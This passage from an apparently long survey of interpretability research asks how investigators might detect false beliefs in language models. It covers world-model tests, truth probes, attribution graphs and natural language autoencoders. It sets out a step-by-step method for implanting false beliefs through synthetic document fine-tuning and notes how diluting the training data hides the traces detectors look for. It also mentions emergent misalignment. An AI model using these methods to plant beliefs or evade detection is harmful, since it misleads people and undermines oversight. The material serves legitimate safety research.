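The detector compares the length of each step with the usual length at that point in 2,000 legal games, and gives a high score if the steps become unusually short after a move. Its AUROC was about 0.68 for illegal moves overall, 0.76 for moves that trapped nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. The overall figure rose to about 0.75 when Cao and colleagues measured the steps in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned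 set. The detector can find an illegal move without a copy of the board, but it doesn't show whether the model mistook the move for a legal one, because the activations might change in the same way when a model recognises an illegal move.

### The streets of Manhattan

A model can make legal moves and still represent its world incorrectly. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that chooses columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, although it keeps no record of the board.

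The main experiment used taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The researchers trained separate models on the shortest routes, on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and on random walks. For new pairs of points, 96% to 99% of the models' routes were valid, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

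They then compared what each model allowed after different routes. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the legal continuations are identical. If the routes reach different places, some continuation will be legal after only one of them. For a pair of routes s1 and s2 that end in different places, the scores are

precision = (differences the model finds that are real) / (all differences the model finds)

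recall = (real differences the model finds) / (all real differences)

A "difference" here is a shortest continuation that is allowed after s1 but not after s2. Routes that end in the same place have no real differences, so a pair scores 1 if the model finds none and 0 otherwise.

| Test | Reads activations? | Shortest routes | Altered street lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next direction is legal | No | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
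| Probe identifies the current intersection | Yes | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Treats routes to the same place alike | No | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinguishes different places: precision | No | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinguishes different places: recall | No | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's directions implied. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. Even the map from the random-walk model had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have to pass over the surrounding streets. Occasional random errors don't explain these false streets, because when the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

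The faulty maps mattered when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen direction with the legal direction it gave the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of directions cut the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut it to 6%. The random-walk model still completed at least 99% of its routes at the 10% rate, so a model can handle many detours despite an incoherent map.

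Only one test here reads activations, the probe for the current intersection, and it didn't reveal the model's false map. The probe could correctly identify the taxi's location while the model was wrong about which streets led away from it. Finding errors about streets in the activations would require probes for the streets themselves. The evidence for the false map is entirely behavioural, and it doesn't show that any activation represents a particular nonexistent street as real. The errors are systematic, but it remains unclear whether they are sincere in the strict sense.

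Othello gave a similar result. The model trained on championship games did about as well as the one trained on random games when tested with checks for legal moves and probes for the board, but it usually failed to treat different openings that led to the same board alike. It also failed as soon as the researchers forced detours. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people, but it scored only 0.21 for treating two different sets of clues alike when they left the same arrangements possible. GPT-4 is an old model, and the taxi results depend on the training method. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a different training objective improved the score for treating routes to the same place alike.

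### Planetary orbits

The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that predicts the positions of planets has learned Newton's law of gravity. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to output the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. The true law is

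F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned nonsense, and different nonsense for each sample of solar systems. For one sample, the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which doesn't involve distance at all. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The researchers' general method, which they call an "inductive bias probe", trains a model on a small new task and studies how it answers new cases. Despite the name, it doesn't read activations. In Othello, for instance, they gave each board an arbitrary value of 0 or 1, trained the model on a few examples, and checked whether different games that reached the same board received the same value. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that had learned to play Othello gave matching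 values about 70% of the time, and so did one that had not. So even if a probe can read the board from a model's activations, the model may not rely on the board when it learns something new.

The orbit model's formulas don't show that it believed in a strange law of gravity. Its original training didn't require it to calculate a force, and the further training may have produced the formulas. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that the original model represented even the planets' coordinates poorly, partly because it treated each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated tokens. They then trained models on continuous coordinates, with some noise added to make the models more stable, and varied how many earlier positions each model could see.

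| Earlier positions the model can see | Fit of probes for gravitational force | Fit of probes for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The scores are R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. The model represented forces, as Newton did, when it had only two positions. It represented the size and shape of the orbit, as Kepler did, when it had a hundred, and its predictions were more accurate. Kepler's description is also correct, so a model that lacks the expected representation may have a different correct one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to choose in advance what a probe looks for. An investigator would therefore have to guess what the model wrongly believes, or at least which quantities its beliefs are about.

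### Implanting a belief

In small worlds, researchers know the truth but have to infer the model's mistakes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, chose the mistakes in advance. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, works as follows:

1. Write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including evidence for it and some of its consequences.
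2. Have a language model propose types of document from that world, such as textbooks and news articles, then ideas for individual documents, and then write them.
3. Have the language model criticise and revise each document.
4. Put a short tag at the start of each document, and mix 40,000 of them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. Train the target model to predict all of this text except the tags.

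The tag cues the model to bring up the subject, making it less likely to mention cakes in unrelated conversations. The documents for each claim total about 20 million tokens. Slocum and colleagues found that documents worked better when they were consistent and stated the claim clearly than when they were vaguer, while realism made little difference. They implanted 24 claims in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. The claims fell into four groups.

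| Group | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts the claim |
| Recent events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Scientific background that conflicts with the claim |
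| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic facts that contradict the claim |

The researchers measured the depth of a belief by how widely the model applied it, how well it survived challenges, and how the activations represented it. To test how widely the model applied the false claim about cake, they asked it to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. To test robustness, they told the model that it had learned something false and should reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth.

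Beliefs implanted by training on documents usually passed both sets of tests, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. A persuasive prompt made the model apply a claim widely, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. Directly editing the weights that link one concept to another rarely produced a coherent belief. Longer reasoning didn't help the model find the mistake. When Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B and made it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, it changed its position in at most 10% of cases. In one example, it noted that 350°F was common advice and still concluded that 450°F was best.

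Some of these beliefs were inconsistent across tasks. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Changing the task might therefore reveal such an error even if rephrasing the question doesn't.

Telling the model that the documents were false had surprisingly little effect. Slocum and colleagues added a notice to each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's belief only in the egregious claims. But when they trained the model on conversations that instructed it to pretend the claim was true, it answered normally once they removed those instructions. A model can evidently learn to repeat a falsehood when told to pretend without adopting it elsewhere.

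### What an ordinary truth probe reads

Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on statements unrelated to the implanted claims, such as whether a named airline was a company or a plant. They tested it on pairs of answers to questions about each claim, where one answer matched the implanted falsehood and the other the original fact. For most claims, apart from the most egregious, the probe usually classified the falsehood as true and the fact as false.

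A probe that reads the model's beliefs should behave this way. The probe was trained on general-knowledge statements, for which the correct labels and the model's representations almost always agree. They disagree on the implanted claims, and there the probe's output matched the model's representations. This is better evidence that a probe can read belief and not just truth than any test on ordinary facts could give. It also means that the probe's output agrees with the model's wrong answer and doesn't expose the error.

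Another explanation is that the probe detects what the model's recent text has asserted. The training documents asserted the false claims many thousands of times, so the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations. Prompting also reversed the probe's classifications, even though the model often abandoned prompted claims under pressure. When Slocum and colleagues told the model to scrutinise its beliefs, the probe's support for prompted claims fell more than its support for claims learned from training documents. A single probe reading can therefore fail to show how firmly the model holds a belief.

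### Probes trained to pick out the falsehoods

The ordinary probe classified the falsehoods as true, but the activations for them might still differ from those for real knowledge in some other way. To test this, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 more subjects about which they implanted nothing. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe on correctly labelled statements about the other 59 and tested it on the one left out.

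These adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They failed on all the claims about events after the training data ended, and on three of the five about recent events. So probes of a model's activations can distinguish many falsehoods that the model accepts from facts that it accepts. It is less clear whether the difference in activations reflects falsity, implausibility or recent training.

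Recent training can't be the whole explanation, because the implanted truths came from the same kind of synthetic document and the probes had to classify those as true. But recent training does leave traces that a probe can use. When the researchers left the implanted truths out of the probe's training, so that it could treat any sign of synthetic documents as a sign of falsehood, the probe caught more of the claims about recent events.

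Slocum and colleagues also compared the direction of one such probe with the features of a sparse autoencoder. The features that counted towards "false" included ones for conspiracy theories, hypothetical situations, and incorrect claims about geography and history. Features for things that are normal or traditional counted towards "true". The synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text. The probe may have partly learned that a claim is suspect if its source presents it as astonishing.

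The best explanation for this pattern is that the probes detect implausibility. They missed the implanted falsehoods that fitted most easily with what the model had already learned, and a probe for falsity itself should not have had that weakness. For an event after the training data ended, nothing the model had learned contradicted the false version, so it's hard to see what in its activations could have marked the claim as false. A cleaner test would implant truths that are implausible given what the model has learned, again with documents that call them surprising. If the probe classified those as false too, it would be detecting implausibility.

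A detector of implausible beliefs would still be useful, since a belief that fits badly with a model's other knowledge deserves checking. But the researchers trained the adversarial probes on other implanted falsehoods that they had already labelled. An investigator looking for a model's natural errors would need a collection of that model's known errors, and couldn't assume that the unknown ones looked similar. Mistakes that the model absorbed from many consistent sources would probably resemble the plausible claims that the probes missed. Slocum and colleagues also warn that a probe may pick out a claim that the model does believe.

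### Traces of narrow training

Implanted beliefs can also be easier to find than natural ones because of how researchers create them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after training on a narrow subject:

δ = h_after − h_before

It takes the average difference over the first five tokens of 10,000 pieces of web text unrelated to the training. This average often reveals what the training was about. For a model trained on false claims about baking cakes, one method of translating the difference into words gave "Culinary" and "masterful". Adding the difference to the model's activations while it answered a request for a joke made it write about cake baking.

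The study gave this information to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty of the models had false claims implanted through synthetic documents. Compared with agents that could only talk to the models, the agent did more than twice as well at identifying the general subject and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

These traces show what a model was recently trained on, and training on true claims could leave them just as easily. Slocum and colleagues found something similar when they told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. The models sometimes named the implanted subject, but they did so about as often when asked for something true. Reading the traces also requires a copy of the model from before the training. If a model picked up its mistake during its original training, there is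 no earlier version that lacks only that mistake.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes most of the trace, though in some cases the model also absorbs the claim less well. With 8,000 synthetic documents, Slocum and colleagues could weaken the trace by adding ordinary text without weakening the belief. A false belief can therefore remain after most of the trace that would lead an investigator to it is gone. Researchers who test a detector on narrowly trained models need to check that it isn't just finding the subject of the training. The model with 40 implanted claims needs this check because Slocum and colleagues left ordinary web pages out of its training data to save compute. The implanted truths help rule out the problem, but only for traces that true and false claims share.

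### Beliefs that come with a role

Prompting or training can also give a model a character with false beliefs. Researchers then know what the character should say, but have to find out whether the model's own representations match those beliefs. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tested this with ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types from past eras. One false claim for Darwin was that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves, which people believed in his time. The researchers compared such claims with falsehoods on similar subjects that the character would have rejected.

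They put the probe's output s on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1:

score = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

They also had the model assert each claim, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift in the probe's score towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
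|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The deeper character training gives the model a short description of the character's outlook, rewards it for answering accordingly, and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in other areas. The table's probe score for emergent misalignment covers only false claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse people who committed them, while its other two figures for emergent misalignment cover thirteen categories of claim.

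Training the model on in-character answers changed what it said far more than what it represented. The model took on the right identity in 98% of tests, but the character's false beliefs scored only 0.43 on average, compared with 0.86 for truths that people of the time accepted. With persona prompts, the probe marked down the character's false beliefs less than other falsehoods for all 15 characters, but this didn't move those beliefs into the range of true statements. Most of these assertions therefore look more like knowing falsehoods than sincere errors.

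Differences in the prompts may explain why this result seems to conflict with the work on implanted beliefs, where a prompt was enough to reverse the probe's classifications. Slocum and colleagues used prompts designed to convince the model that a claim was true, while the persona prompts assigned it an identity. They also found that training a model to pretend doesn't implant a belief, which fits this explanation. So does the earlier observation that telling Gemini it was Qwen had a different effect from telling it to pretend to be Qwen. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of prompt on the same claims with the same probe.

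Models trained on in-character answers were more likely to defend claims with higher probe scores. They defended about 7% of claims scoring one standard deviation below average and about 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21), so the probe score for a single claim is a poor predictor of whether the model will defend it.

Emergent misalignment is the most worrying case for anyone looking for false beliefs, because the researchers didn't choose those beliefs. A Qwen model trained only to write insecure code showed the same shift towards accepting false claims about historical atrocities. The shift was partial, and the probe may have been responding to something other than belief. But the result suggests that training can change what a model represents as true on subjects that nobody thought to check.

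Training can also change the truth direction. After emergent misalignment, the cosine between the old and new directions in Llama was about 0.58, where 1 means no change and 0 means a right angle. After deeper character training it averaged 0.40. The researchers therefore trained a new probe for each model. The character-trained Llama denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, and the new probe also gave lower scores to truths that the character's contemporaries had rejected. The old probe didn't show that drop, so an investigator would need to retrain the probe to see it, using statements on which the changed model's beliefs are still correct.

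## Tracing a wrong answer through features and circuits

If investigators can see what a model's belief is based on, they can check that basis as well as the belief itself, and bad grounds are sometimes easier to recognise than a false conclusion. An early example comes from a medical model simple enough to read directly.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But another model, built from readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

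In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana recalls telling the project's doctors about the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average. The models had learned this rule, so a hospital that followed them might have sent these patients home.

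More testing on the same records wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same care. Reading the model's conclusion about a patient wouldn't have helped much either, since "low risk" is a reasonable conclusion for many people with pneumonia. The rule showed why the model reached its conclusion. Anyone might have found the rule odd, but the doctors were needed to explain why the data supported it and why acting on it would be dangerous.

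The project chose a simpler, readable model over the neural networks. The researchers knew how to correct the networks for asthma, but they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate readable model on records of 14,199 patients. Its risk score is a sum:

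score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one fact about the patient, such as age, changes the score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts, and β₀ is a constant. The model's AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. In this model, too, asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor can delete or redraw that curve. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

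### Splitting an activation into features

A language model has no set of curves for an expert to look through. Sparse autoencoders try to provide something similar by rebuilding each activation from a few features. In the version that Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used in *Do I Know This Entity?*, the rebuilt activation is

x̂ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

where each dⱼ is a learned direction, aⱼ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The autoencoder calculates each aⱼ from the original activation x and sets it to zero if it falls below a threshold. Training minimises the loss

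L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of active features)

The first term penalises differences between the original and the rebuilt activation. The second charges a price, λ, for every feature used.

Suppose x is (4, 2.5), b is zero and λ is 0.5. Two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild x exactly, with a loss of 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. One feature with direction (0.8, 0.6) and an activity of 4.7 rebuilds x as (3.76, 2.82), with a loss of 0.16 + 0.5 = 0.66. Training therefore favours the single feature, although it leaves part of the activation unexplained.

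Researchers don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for, as they do with a probe. They label the features afterwards by examining the text that activates them, often with a language model's help. These labels can be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

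### From features to an answer

A list of active features doesn't show which of them led to the answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), a team at Anthropic, trace this with attribution graphs, which they introduced in *Circuit Tracing*. Besides attention, each layer of a language model contains an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes the information at each position. The method works as follows:

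1. Train a "cross-layer transcoder", whose features read the activation at one layer and help to rebuild the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and later ones. The loss again combines a reconstruction error with a penalty for active features.
2. Put these features in place of the MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. For the prompt under study, add back whatever the features failed to rebuild, as "error nodes", and fix attention to the pattern it had in the original model. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
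4. Calculate how much each feature s contributes to each later feature t: A = aₛ · w, where aₛ is the activity of s and w is the weight of the connection from s to t.
5. Remove the nodes and connections that have little influence on the answer.

The last step typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. A graph of these steps is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by replacing the Texas features with California features in that model,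 which changed the answer to "Sacramento".

They also traced some simple medical cases. In one, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe abdominal pain and high blood pressure, and the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt didn't mention it. Their largest input came from pregnancy, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

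In a less reassuring case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain, partly because of features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart). Those features received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was comparing possible diagnoses. A doctor might approve of the question but still want to know why the model was considering that diagnosis.

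### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Ferrando and colleagues used features to study how a model decides whether it can answer a question. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right, and "unknown" if it got every fact wrong. Then they scored each feature by

s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it)

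and reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown names. One of the best features responded to LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown and to "Turquoise Submarine".

These features affect whether the model answers. In the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model, strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. These changes were large, about twice the size of the activation itself, so they are better evidence that the features can control refusals than of how much they normally do.

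Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress this group. The model answered "Basketball" for Michael Jordan but responded that it couldn't identify the sport of Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

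This mechanism can fail without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study. On the Karpathy question, several known-answer features were active, though less strongly than for Michael Jordan. Suppressing them substantially strengthened the "can't answer" features and eventually made the model decline.

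The trace shows that the model's apparent confidence depended on recognising Karpathy's name, not on recalling a paper. An investigator could find that suspicious without knowing who wrote the ImageNet paper. The trace doesn't show that the model represented Karpathy as the author, because once it had started to answer, it could have guessed a famous paper from the right field. The clearer false belief is about the model's own knowledge, because its known-answer features were active even though it didn't know the answer. This could help explain why Cheang and colleagues found errors about familiar subjects so hard to detect.

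Activating the unknown-name features on the Michael Jordan question wasn't enough to make the model decline, so the mechanism explains only part of the model's behavior. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that were more active before wrong answers than before right ones. The best one in an older Gemma model responded to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, and predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.732.

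### Two arithmetic cases

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When asked how, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The attribution graph showed that it had instead combined two results to get 95. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, and another used the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

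The researchers tested the memorised-fact feature on a task where the sum was less obvious. The model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and predicted the year 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year to 1998.

The model's explanation was false, but it probably wasn't a lie. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but learned to add through a separate process during training. They conclude that it has no insight into its own method. Most sincere errors have to be checked against facts outside the model, but this claim is about the model's own computation, so tracing that computation can show that the claim is false. The same applies to any false account that a model gives of its own reasoning, provided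 that the trace is accurate.

In 2024, the nonprofit research lab Transluce investigated why Meta's Llama 3.1 8B made a different kind of error, judging the decimal 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. Its researchers used automatically written descriptions to interpret individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. Some of the active neurons respond to the September 11 attacks and others to Bible verses. These associations make the mistake understandable, since verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When the researchers switched off such neurons, the model answered correctly.

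That correction suggests that the model could compare the numbers but irrelevant associations interfered. If so, the answer was closer to a slip than to a settled false belief. Either way, the researchers already knew the answer was wrong when they began. Someone who didn't know which number was larger might have learned from the Bible neurons that the answer had a strange basis. But the approximate sum of 92 also looks strange, and it helped produce the correct answer, 95.

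### What the traces leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, the published accounts cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. A trained person can usually get the overall picture from a graph in one to two hours, but checking it by intervention may take longer. Other groups can now trace small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with the open tools that Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe.

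Some of the gaps come from the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues ran a replacement for an 18-layer test model without corrections on a varied set of prompts, limited to cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of them. Error nodes correct for the differences on any one prompt, but researchers can't interpret them. If a mistake enters through an error node, the graph shows that something influenced the answer but not what it was.

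The graphs show what information attention moved between positions, but they also leave out why it was moved. In Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-name feature made later parts of the model attend less to the name, which interfered with recalling facts about it. An attribution graph with fixed attention would miss that effect.

A graph can also be wrong about the steps it shows. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested the method on a toy model that performs logical operations and whose real mechanism was known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that produced the same behaviour. The penalty for active features can encourage this, because the sum uses fewer of them. In real language models, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes gave very different explanations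 of the same behaviour.

This matters for finding false beliefs, which may appear at an intermediate step between the prompt and the answer. Suppose a model wrongly placed Dallas in Oklahoma and answered "Oklahoma City". A faithful graph would show the mistake at the intermediate step, while a graph that connected Dallas directly to the answer would hide it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding no problem in a model with their present methods would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

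### Features compared with plain probes

If features correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe built from them should work better than one trained on raw activations, at least when examples are scarce or labels are unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. Their feature-based probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. In most comparisons, they used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with feature-based probes among the options and once without.

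Adding the feature-based probes gave no meaningful improvement. With plenty of balanced data, they were selected for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. They didn't help with scarce data, unbalanced classes or randomly flipped labels. On eight datasets where the test examples differed from the training examples, they often did worse than logistic regression. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but the score fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French.

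An apparent advantage can also come from a weak comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues measured how often feature-based probes won under three conditions:

| Feature-based probe reads | Plain probe reads | Feature-based probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or all tokens, whichever validates better | Last token or all tokens, whichever validates better | 8.7% |

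*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites two other discouraging results for sparse autoencoders. In a 2025 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave the method a lower priority. AxBench found that even simple methods steer models better than sparse autoencoders do.

*HalluSAE* (2026), however, reports that features detected hallucinations better than ordinary activations did, and held up better when the subject changed. It also identifies features linked to particular kinds of error, such as shifted numbers and confused names. This needn't contradict Kantamneni and colleagues, who found that features did better on some individual datasets. But plain probes are hard to outperform on this task. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), they reached AUROCs of 0.904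 to 0.925 on TruthfulQA and at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA. A language model wrote the wrong answers in HaluEval-QA, so the result there may partly reflect differences in writing style.

The case for using features instead of plain probes to detect known kinds of error is therefore weak. The more distinctive use of features is to suggest what a classifier relies on, which a high score doesn't reveal.

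### Errors that nobody had flagged

Kantamneni and colleagues found two unexpected dataset problems this way. One dataset tested whether text written by people could be distinguished from text written by ChatGPT. A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers checked the data and found that the AI text more often ended in a full stop and the human text in a space. As with asthma, the prediction worked on the available data for a reason that wouldn't hold elsewhere.

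The other dataset contained sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature often differed from the labels, and many of the sentences it picked out were in fact ungrammatical. The researchers had three language models classify 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, the single feature matched the majority more often than a probe trained on the faulty labels did. Such a feature is useful when labels may contain mistakes, because the autoencoder learned it without using the labels. But the three models could have made the same mistakes as each other, and a plain probe could also have exposed both problems.

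Studies that look for a model's own errors mostly start from answers known to be right or wrong. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and uses it to judge whether the step is correct. It covers logic, arithmetic and school mathematics problems, whose answers researchers can check. Such a method might flag a faulty calculation in new text, but it is less likely to flag a step that accurately recalls a falsehood from the training data, because recalling a falsehood may look much like recalling a fact.

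In 2026, Anthropic tried using attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. The assessment covers behavior such as sabotage and cheating on tasks, not mistaken beliefs about the world in general. No published work appears to have used these methods to discover a false belief about the outside world that nobody already suspected.

Scale is one reason. Caruana's pneumonia model has 56 terms, so a doctor could look at all of them. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, and a graph for one prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections even after pruning. Investigators have to choose which answers to trace, and they have little reason to choose a confident false answer on a familiar subject.

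## Written descriptions of what activations contain

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect, and nobody would train one to check whether a model mistakes its user for a Russian speaker unless they already suspected it. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit, but someone still has to interpret their features. In May 2026, a team at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes any activation in plain English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An investigator might come across a false belief just by reading these descriptions.

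### From numbers to text and back

An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Suppose Claude Opus 4.6 has to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it".

1. The researchers record the activation at the line break, about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, and scale it to a length of 1.
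2. They give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and insert the activation where one of the prompt's tokens would normally go.
3. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages. Here they mention comic verse and a line that will probably end in "rabbit".
4. The reconstructor reads this text without seeing the poem or the original activation, and produces its own version of the activation.
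5. The researchers compare the two activations.

The closer the match, the higher the verbalizer's reward:

r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation and ĥ is the reconstructed one. Suppose activations had only two numbers and h was (0.6, 0.8). If the reconstructor turned the description mentioning "rabbit" into (0.8, 0.6), the reward would be −(0.2² + 0.2²) = −0.08. If it turned a vaguer description into (1, 0), the reward would be −(0.4² + 0.8²) = −0.80. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the first. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reconstruct the original activation more closely from each description.

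Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of the match as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

This score is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the mean activation and 1 for a perfect one. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

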